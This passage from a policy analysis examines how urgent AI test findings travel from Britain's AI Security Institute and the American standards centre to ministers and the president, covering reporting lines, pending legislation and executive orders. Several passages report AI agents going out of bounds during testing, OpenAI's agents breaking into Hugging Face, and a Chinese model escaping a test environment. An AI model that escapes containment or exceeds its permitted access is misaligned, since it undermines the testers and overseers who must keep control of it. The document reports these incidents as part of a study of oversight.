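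All of the incidents happened in testing or development. Some of the environments had faulty settings, and some agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. AISI works alongside the NCSC, and Narayan added that existing security measures of the kind the NCSC recommends, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented every incident.

Narayan gave no date for AISI's incident, its discovery or the first report to a minister. The discovery itself may have been slow. Narayan listed real-time monitoring of tests among the improvements under way at AISI, which implies that staff had been checking at least some tests only afterwards. If that happened here, an agent could have been out of bounds for some time before anyone noticed. Even a one-hour deadline for informing a minister would not have shortened that part of the delay.

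Narayan was probably the first minister to hear about AISI's incident. The July reorganisation changed the senior minister above the institute, but Narayan remained AI minister. By September Narayan was also working with the security minister on whether the government's cyber security standards should cover autonomous AI in more detail. The date Burnham heard about the incident is not public.

People outside government waited longer. Ministers made their statement five to ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Parliament does not normally sit in August, which explains part of the delay. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about reporting requirements three days before Narayan made the statement, in a letter that UK Parliament published. The statement does not answer the letter, though officials may have finished most of the text before the letter arrived.

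Two days after the statement, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had, for the first time, released a model without first submitting it to AISI. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. Davey was asking about a Financial Times report, so the exchange does not show that AISI had told the prime minister about the unsubmitted model, although it may have.

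By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI lost 17 days of access to new models because of the White House's request later that month. A Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, assured Parliament on 3 December that AISI continues to test the most capable models before their release (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA: Anthropic*). Even so, the episode had shown that the prime minister's most important source of independent results depended on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington.

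### What MPs said about AISI's powers

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, discussed this dependence in *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November. It pointed out that AISI lacked guaranteed access to models and that voluntary cooperation did not ensure that companies would disclose incidents. Byrne referred to the report when questioning Burnham twelve days later.

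The first of the ten gaps on the committee's list, which bears directly on urgent findings, is that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or where the thresholds of risk lie. The committee says the government must decide what risk is acceptable, because it is accountable to Parliament, and that researchers should inform those decisions. That division of labour is reasonable, but ministers have not decided how far a model would have to get in a simulated attack to pose an unacceptable risk. AISI can measure a model's progress but has no authority to set that limit, so its testers must guess whether an alarming result exceeds it.

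The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was concerned with developers when it raised the lack of mandatory incident reporting. But AISI, which receives incident reports, has also had an incident of its own to disclose since the summer. A reporting duty that covered only companies would exclude AISI because it is a state laboratory.

Beyond AISI, the committee recommended combining targeted laws with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, protections for people's digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It also warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can bring together people with the right skills, and wanted AISI's access to talent protected. A faster line to the prime minister would be of little use if AISI lost the staff who can recognise urgent findings to better-paid jobs.

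At one of the hearings behind the report, on 13 October, de Zoete gave evidence on the same panel as Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department (programme for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). This makes Little somewhat more likely than Romeo to be the unnamed official AISI's directors answer to, although committees also invite witnesses for reasons other than reporting lines.

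### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter to Burnham was dated Sunday, the day before the prime minister was due to appear before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. On Monday afternoon, Burnham told the committee that the letter had come in "yesterday, actually", read two passages aloud and promised to publish it in full. The prime minister's office put it online at 3.24 that afternoon, and AISI posted it as well.

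The first passage, as recorded in the Liaison Committee's official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), is about how companies build AI. The directors wrote that developers now use AI to make their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, particularly whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

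In the second passage they concluded, while remaining highly uncertain, that on the present course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm. Neither passage contains a test score, a date or a threshold. Burnham read out the considered opinion of two well-informed officials about where the technology is heading, not a capability finding about a particular model.

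Burnham quoted the directors' doubts but then went a little further, telling the Liaison Committee that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Journalists shortened the message again, and none of the following three headlines included the words "highly uncertain". PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 2.58 p.m., almost half an hour before readers could check the letter. Josh Self's *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’* (2026) followed within the hour, and Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) appeared the next day.

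In this case the loss did little damage because anyone could check the original, which would not be possible with a classified warning. If three officials each shortened such a warning slightly before it reached No 10, the prime minister could receive a confident statement where the testers had written a tentative one, or the reverse.

### Direct access or a planned announcement

The letter seems at first to show that AISI can go straight to the prime minister. The two directors addressed it to Burnham, and it arrived on the day they dated it, during a weekend. Burnham quoted it without mentioning Narayan or any other minister as an intermediary, and he named AISI as one of the sources of the warning. If AISI had to send everything through a minister's private office, the letter would probably not have reached him in a day.

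Burnham's own account, however, makes it very unlikely that the letter prompted the announcement, because the plans he described could hardly have been arranged overnight. The chair, Meg Hillier, opened the hearing by asking about a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) the previous Friday. Before anyone had raised the wider dangers of AI, Burnham said there was "something significant to say about AI" and asked whether this was the right moment (Liaison Committee). When Byrne's question gave him the opening, he had four principles ready: humans must keep control of AI at every level, developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve good ends. A session at the palace was also planned for later, since the King had been bringing people together on the subject.

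The preparation went back months. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and he told the Liaison Committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. In Byrne's longer transcript, Burnham insisted that his remarks were not off the cuff and said they drew on AISI and on direct conversations with other leaders and the leading AI companies, including Anthropic. Some people in the companies had told the government that it needed to intervene, because they too were worried about the acceleration. By the time the letter came, the prime minister had already heard its main message from several sources, quite possibly including AISI's directors in person.

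The planned-announcement reading is therefore stronger, but Burnham's account does not establish that No 10 asked for the letter, saw a draft or influenced its wording. De Zoete and Burnikell may have decided for themselves to write, knowing that the hearing was coming and that a letter on the Sunday would be useful on the Monday. Planning would not make their judgement less sincere either. A government that wanted a simple endorsement would have been unlikely to request a letter containing two admissions of high uncertainty.

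The DWP attack took place only two days before the date of the letter and made the subject timely, but it is a doubtful third explanation because the passages Burnham read do not mention attacks on public services. They are about how companies develop AI and whether people can keep control of it.

Both readings can be partly right. Including AISI's directors in the preparation of a major speech gives them valuable access to the prime minister's office, which will know whom to contact next time. But the episode doesn't show whether they could have reached Burnham with something No 10 did not expect, because he had already decided to talk about AI and wanted evidence to quote.

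The policy moved quickly after that, and by 3 December Elmore was repeating Burnham's "four key guardrails" in Reed and Elmore's exchange about Anthropic. But the guardrails, the promised technical standards and the new Cabinet committee are all decisions on a scale of months, so delivering the letter a day earlier or later would not have changed them.

### How fast an alert could travel

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the government had prepared for an attack like the one on the DWP and put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action, taking services offline to protect people's data. By Monday the prime minister could confirm that the attackers had used AI tools, that regular payments were continuing and that there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data. Burnham had also ordered an investigation and asked the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.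 It is not publicly known whether the government has also rehearsed a response to AISI discovering that an unreleased model could carry out such an attack.

None of the three cases tested this. The Mythos result led to general advice for businesses, the September statement came after the incidents were over, and the letter dealt with a danger that might take months or years to arrive. Ministers also had reasons to want each message. Kendall and Jarvis were asking companies to improve their defences, Narayan had to respond to incidents already in the news, and Burnham was launching a campaign. A finding that would embarrass the government, or anger a company whose cooperation AISI needs, might reach ministers more slowly.

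The one-day delivery in November also measures only the last step. De Zoete and Burnikell must have formed their view before they wrote it down, but how long before is unknown. To judge how quickly AISI can raise an alarm, an outsider would need to know, for at least one finding, when a tester first saw the result, when the directors heard, when a minister first heard and when No 10 heard. A parliamentary committee could ask for those four times in the Mythos case without asking for any technical detail of the attack.

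## To whom the American centre answers in the Commerce Department

The American centre's formal reporting line is simpler than AISI's. The centre's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, who answers to President Trump. Since July 2026, however, one official has directed both the centre and NIST, and by November some of the staff were reportedly also answering informally to the White House.

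### The formal chain

The NIST director also serves as Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, and so is more senior than the title suggests. Burkhardt (2025) used both titles in *NIST Announcements* while filling the posts temporarily. The Senate confirmed the present holder, Arvind Raman, on 18 May 2026, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). Raman, NIST's eighteenth director, was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department chooses the head of the centre.

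The centre is part of NIST, which treats it as one of its own programmes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, instead calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". But when Lutnick reorganised the centre in 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) specified that it would "continue to operate within NIST". In late 2026 NIST was still issuing the centre's drafts under the name "NIST CAISSI", using the initials of its newest title. The Associated Press story also mentions that the head of the centre's "parent institute" is the centre's acting director, which would be odd if the centre were independent. The story may have meant that the testers judge models independently, but none of the announcements gives their director a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

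### A tester inside a standards agency

Like NIST, the centre measures things and writes guidelines that others may adopt. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks are to help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cannot order a company to delay a release or repair a model.

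The centre's lack of power over companies probably helps its testers get access to models, since a company might be less cooperative with an agency that could fine it. In March, NIST (2026) presented slides describing agreements with three leading AI companies that gave the centre privileged access to models before and after release. The companies also waived their terms of service so that the testers could try to break the models' safeguards. In return, the centre shares its results with the companies confidentially.

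A standards agency also works slowly, partly because it consults the public. The centre's draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Consultation improves the standard, but urgent findings need a separate procedure, and NIST has not published one.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos and Fable. The centre played only a peripheral part in the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. People close to the president, including the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, fought over the outcome. Transformer concluded that nobody in the federal government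 or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

The testers and the department's export-control officials both work under Lutnick, so a result could in principle pass from one group to the other within the department. The June case suggests that information did move around the administration but had little influence on the people who received it. A better reporting line would not fix that by itself, but it would let a committee establish afterwards who had read the test results before making the decision.

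### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Under its new list of tasks, the centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American AI with that of rival states, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and guard American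 companies against burdensome rules abroad.

The same statement designated the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre more tasks, seventeen by the count in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. So by 2025 some of the centre's work was already being assigned by the White House, though the centre was accountable through Commerce.

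The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October the press was calling the centre by its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of the order. NIST's current list of tasks repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It refers to "NIST staff" where the 2025 list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in writing standards. The centre kept its role as industry's point of contact.

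That role establishes where companies should bring models for testing, but not where the centre's staff should take an alarming result. The Office of the National Cyber Director also deals with the companies, and in September it approached OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping new models from British testers. An AI company with bad news to report might well try a contact in the White House first.

### Three heads in four months

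In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but Burns lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying it picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join.

The difference matters for accountability because it bears on who can dismiss the director. The department says Lutnick's officials changed their minds, while Transformer says the White House overruled them on an appointment three levels below the president. Transformer's account seems more likely, since the Associated Press also wrote that the department had hired and then fired a director within days, and officials had an obvious reason to present the change as their own. A director who knows this history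 might hesitate to report a finding that the White House would dislike.

Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had worked at the White House science office. Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after being appointed. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department's spokesman had simply called Fall the centre's next director. Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST, and the department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". Almost sixteen weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

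The vacancy at first seems to make the reporting chain faster. A result now goes directly from the testers to Raman and then to Lutnick. Raman also outranks Fall, and an under secretary can probably reach the secretary more easily than the head of a small centre can.

But the vacancy also removes the only other person whose position would make them an obvious choice to send a result up the reporting chain. When both posts are filled, the centre's director can judge a result that evening, and the NIST director can question it or take it up if the centre's director hesitates. Nobody fills either role when only one person is in post. If Raman is on a long flight, two links in the chain are missing at once, and on an ordinary day Raman has the rest of NIST to run.

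If Raman cannot be reached, someone else at the centre could call Lutnick's office. NIST's slides from March list Andrew Kane as chief of staff, and Transformer names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Either would presumably recognise an urgent finding, and Christiano would be well placed to explain it, but no published rule authorises either of them to make the call.

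Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the delay dangerous in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna cited Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the centre and AISI had tested together in July. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and in August it escaped from another organisation's test environment. The July tests show that the centre's technical staff continued their work around the time their director left. The vacancy is therefore more likely to delay what happens after a test than the test itself.

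### What the centre can afford

According to the Associated Press, the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre may spend over two years. On that basis, AISI has almost six times as much money, and more than three times the staff. The two budget ratios differ mainly because they use different totals for the American centre, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

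Money affects reporting mainly through staffing. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Having experts take turns being on call at home costs far less, but they must be able to tell a real breakthrough from a faulty test in the middle of the night. AISI can share this work among a much larger staff.

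### Reporting informally to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Its statement referred instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from a council of advisers.

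The story doesn't name the office, and no later report appears to have identified it. The best clue came a few weeks before the story, on 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information. It said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around April.

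By the summer, Senator Budd was already treating Cairncross and Kratsios as the people in charge. On 26 June he wrote to them about the halt to the centre's published evaluations (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, received a copy, along with four other officials.

The unnamed office is therefore probably OSTP or the Office of the National Cyber Director. The two stories may still describe different arrangements, since the Associated Press described an informal request and a single office, while The Information described a planned transfer to two superiors. In either case, Lutnick remains formally responsible for the centre, and Congress still funds it through his department. However, a tester with an alarming result might now have to inform two superiors, and nothing published establishes which should be told first.

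Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the administration could politicise the centre's judgements and officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could make policy in the public interest. Others say that working closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

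The critics have the better evidence so far. If The Information's account is right, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its evaluations about two months after Lutnick invited White House officials to help manage it. Reporting through NIST offered little protection either, because the centre was inside NIST the whole time. There is some evidence for the promised prominence, since Johnson wrote in July that the White House was relying more on the centre's work to determine which models were a step change in capability. There is no evidence yet for the promised money, and Congress would have to vote for most of it.

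An official who keeps an urgent finding from the public may still want the president to know it. A White House that distrusts Chinese AI would presumably be glad to hear that a Chinese model was dangerous, but a bad result for an American model that the president had just praised would be harder to report. If a political appointee read the result first and softened it, and neither Raman nor Lutnick had seen the original, nobody above the testers would be able to notice the change.

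### What H.R. 9363 would change

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026, with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors (U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). The bill would establish the centre in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, keeps the centre inside NIST and gives it no regulatory power.

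The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the under secretary who heads NIST, would appoint the director within three months of enactment. The draft calls that under secretary the Under Secretary for "Standards and Innovation", presumably by mistake, as Raman's title is Standards and Technology. The director would need relevant experience but would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a White House could still remove another director after four days.

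The only compulsory report to Congress would be an annual one, which the secretary would send to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within 90 days of the president's budget. It would cover the centre's spending, goals and staffing gaps, along with any new AI capabilities that could affect national or economic security. Presidents usually submit a budget early in the year, so the report would be due in the spring. If a model developed the ability to hack into power stations in June, the report might not cover it until the following spring.

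Under another clause, which matters more for urgent findings, the director "may submit assessments and recommendations directly" to the National Security Council, which the president chairs, and to OSTP. The director would also have a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy. The clause would let the director lawfully bypass a NIST head or commerce secretary who preferred to wait. But it would not require the director to submit anything, and the draft doesn't specify a time limit or which test results should prompt a submission.

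The bill would also restrict what the government could do with such a warning. Federal, state and local authorities could not use information that a company had provided for the centre's work to regulate the company's related activities. If a company lent the centre an unreleased model and testers found that it could take over a hospital network unaided, the director could tell the National Security Council immediately, but the company could argue that the government may not use the finding to block the release. Whether the company is right might depend on whether a result that testers produced from its model counts as information the company provided, which the draft does not specify.

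In other respects the centre would have more freedom. It could run classified and unclassified evaluations, and the director could decide to publish them, subject to NIST's usual review and companies' consent to release their own information. The secretary could also study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the energy, war or state departments.

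Funding divided the bill's supporters more than the reporting line did. The draft authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called "insufficient" in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, along with one to lift the draft's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

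The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists the amendments it adopted, including one that would have the centre assess progress towards AI that carries out AI research by itself. None of the amendments concerns urgent reports, according to the committee's summaries. In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest step, and no floor vote appears to have followed by early December. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

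### The Commerce chain under the five-part test

| Part | Published arrangements in early December 2026 | Under the committee's draft of H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the centre has a list of risks to study but no result that staff must report | None |
| Sender | No named post; Raman is the obvious candidate | The director, who may send a finding but need not |
| Recipient | None for urgent findings; Lutnick is next in the formal chain | The National Security Council and OSTP |
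| Deadline | None | None for urgent findings; an annual report to Congress |
| Fallback | None | The director could bypass Commerce, but nobody stands in for the director |

NIST's March slides come closest to setting out in writing whom the centre informs. They describe a taskforce of federal agencies that the centre chairs. One of the taskforce's goals is to "distribute findings to key partners" in the national security community. A monthly bulletin could meet that goal, and the slides do not mention the president or the secretary.

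Lutnick's place in the chain helps somewhat, because a commerce secretary has access to the president and could pass a finding to Trump the same day he received it. But the published rules do not require Raman to tell Lutnick, or Lutnick to tell Trump. The informal arrangement with the White House may well be quicker, but it also fails the test because none of its terms are public.

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department's reporting chain has no published route for urgent findings, though an internal or classified one may exist. H.R. 9363 would create a partial route. It specifies who would send findings and who would receive them, but it sets no trigger or deadline and provides only an incomplete fallback.

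## How AI findings reach the White House and the security agencies

A national security memorandum that Joe Biden issued on 24 October 2024 required the American centre to report to the president. Donald Trump ended that requirement on 5 June 2026. Since then, the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, has led the work of judging which models are dangerous, under rules that the White House has mostly not published.

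### The duty to report, and its end

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, 180 days to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and the ability to build other models that could do these things. The institute then had to share the risks it found with the national security adviser, the developer and, "as appropriate", other agencies. It apparently had to tell the adviser before the company released the model, though the wording is not conclusive. If so, a company could have moved the deadline by changing its release date.

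A written report was due to the president, through the national security adviser, within 270 days (by 21 July 2025) and at least once a year after that. It had to summarise the tests, state whether any model had needed fixes and whether they worked, and assess how good the testing methods were.

If the institute or another agency determined that a model could significantly harm public safety, the memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for telling the developer. The public text did not require anyone to tell the president or the adviser at that moment. The drafters may have thought such a requirement too obvious to write down, or may have put it in the classified annex.

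Biden also required any agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI to send the institute the results within 30 days of finishing them, subject to the rules on classified information. The Energy Department, which led on nuclear risks, had to send the president its own yearly report and recommend whether the government should take corrective action. The institute's report did not have to include such a recommendation.

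Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But he left the memorandum in force for more than a year, so the first annual report fell due under him. No public document appears to show whether the centre sent it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ended the duty because it "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and the guidance issued under it. Trump addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary. According to the White House, its main purpose is to give soldiers and intelligence officers the best AI. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to send standard testing methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, but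 the public text does not require them to send test results.

If an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly breached the memorandum's policies, the head of the agency must personally report the exception in writing to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days. The memorandum has no such reporting rule for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

A classified annex, due by 3 September, might contain a reporting line for AI findings. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the phrase elsewhere in its public text, so the annex may use it. However, the definition covers failures, data leaks and attacks affecting AI systems. It does not clearly cover a discovery that somebody else's model can attack a power grid.

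In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, describes the change as bringing testing in-house. Biden had a civilian standards body test frontier models, while Trump's memorandum has the security agencies develop their own ways to check the AI they buy. Nguyen broadly approves, because agencies that depend on systems they did not build need some way to trust them. But checking that a purchased system works as intended serves a different purpose from testing what a model could do if an adversary used it, and only the second kind of test normally produces urgent findings.

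### The TRAINS Taskforce

Four weeks after Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to carry out the memorandum's approach. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

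The members were to work together to develop tests, attack models to find their weaknesses and write risk assessments. This gave the institute a way to get help from people with classified knowledge. An expert on nerve agents at a national laboratory can tell whether a model's answer would help a poisoner, while a software engineer at NIST probably can't.

TRAINS also spread findings across agencies. An NSA officer who took part in a joint test would know the result at once and could report it up through the Defense Department, regardless of what Commerce did. But each member would have followed its own agency's rules, and the founding announcement does not mention a shared alert procedure or a duty to inform the White House.

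The TRAINS taskforce continued after the change of president and the centre's renaming. In May 2026, NIST noted that it had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies. A month later, Trump rescinded the memorandum whose approach the taskforce was implementing, and with it other agencies' duty to share their results. TRAINS did not automatically end with the memorandum, because the institute had created it itself, and there seems to be no announcement of its closure. The taskforce may still meet, but its members now cooperate voluntarily, and since June they have also had a rival process to staff.

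### The June order and the NSA's threshold

That rival process comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published three days later. It gave the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department) and CISA 60 days to build a system for testing frontier models. They had to consult the science adviser, the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, and the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director. The order does not name the centre.

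The system has a classified part and a voluntary part. The agencies use classified tests to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

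The voluntary part of the order sets up a framework that lets companies ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the company and the government choose together. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government only two days would still comply. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or any other permission to release a model.

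The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nobody has a duty to tell the president. But two of the people the NSA director must consult, the cyber director and the science adviser, work directly for the president, so the White House should learn of a decision on a powerful model before the NSA director makes it. This is the most reliable path to the White House that any published American document sets out for findings. It has no time limit, however, and a designation is not in itself a warning. Companies may ask about a model long before anyone outside has used it, and most designations could be routine.

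The order names no role in testing models for the national security adviser, who was the channel to the president under Biden. It mentions the adviser only in its instructions on defending government networks.

The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so the NSA's threshold would not apply if testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a virus. Under Biden's memorandum, the institute had to include biological and chemical weapons in its tests and share the risks it found with the national security adviser. The centre still lists those weapons among its subjects, but since June it has had no written duty to tell the adviser about the risks it finds.

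The Congressional Research Service warned Congress that the voluntary design could leave gaps if large developers declined to take part, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also said that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

### The halt to published evaluations

By 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a pause while agencies carry out the order and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind it. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

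Unnamed officials told the Journal that the security concern was that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this, and its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. It is unclear whether these officials thought the reports themselves were dangerous or simply wanted the government to give a single message on a sensitive subject.

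If the worry was about the reports, it was partly justified. An evaluation that describes how a model broke into a network can guide the next attacker, and criminals can use even a bare score to choose a model. But this is a weaker reason to stop everything, because an editor can cut the method from a report and leave the conclusion, as software testers routinely do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions the centre's published evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

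The Commerce Department's announcement of the May testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI later disappeared from its website, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link then led to the centre's home page, and neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained the change.

Rivalry is another possible motive for the halt. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. A testing unit that publishes its results is hard to replace quietly, because outsiders can compare them with its successor's. The centre's customers wanted it strengthened, and OpenAI had called for that a week before the news broke.

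In the autumn, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made the broader criticism that Americans must take important judgements about AI on "institutional faith" when they should have evidence they can verify. Secrecy also removes a safeguard inside government. When the centre published its findings, an official who softened a bad result on its way to the president risked being contradicted by the centre's report a few weeks later. That risk is now gone, at least for American models, unless somebody leaks the result.

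Senator Budd wrote to the White House in June about the reports having stopped. By August Congress had started asking why, according to ABC News. According to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026), Senators Cantwell and Rounds also called in October for federal agencies to test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape test environments, and to set new safety standards. By November the centre still was not publishing its evaluations.

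Partners still publish some of the centre's work. On 28 October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The tests give outsiders a new way to measure models, but they don't replace the government's own verdict on a particular model.

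### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that White House staff went through the finished framework with invited companies on 4 August, and that companies without an invitation did not learn what it contained.

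The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order makes the tests and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework itself. A White House official conceded to Axios that it was unclassified, but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) takes the word "baffling" from a critic. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and it seems to have remained so into December.

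The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may see the rulebook. The government is supposed to be checking these companies' models or chips. Members of Congress and allied governments have to rely on leaks, which AI Now found contained little about the main AI safety concerns.

The British government did not answer, and may not have known, when Axios asked in August whether it would count as a trusted partner with early access. The White House's short-lived request in September to withhold models from British testers did not clarify Britain's status.

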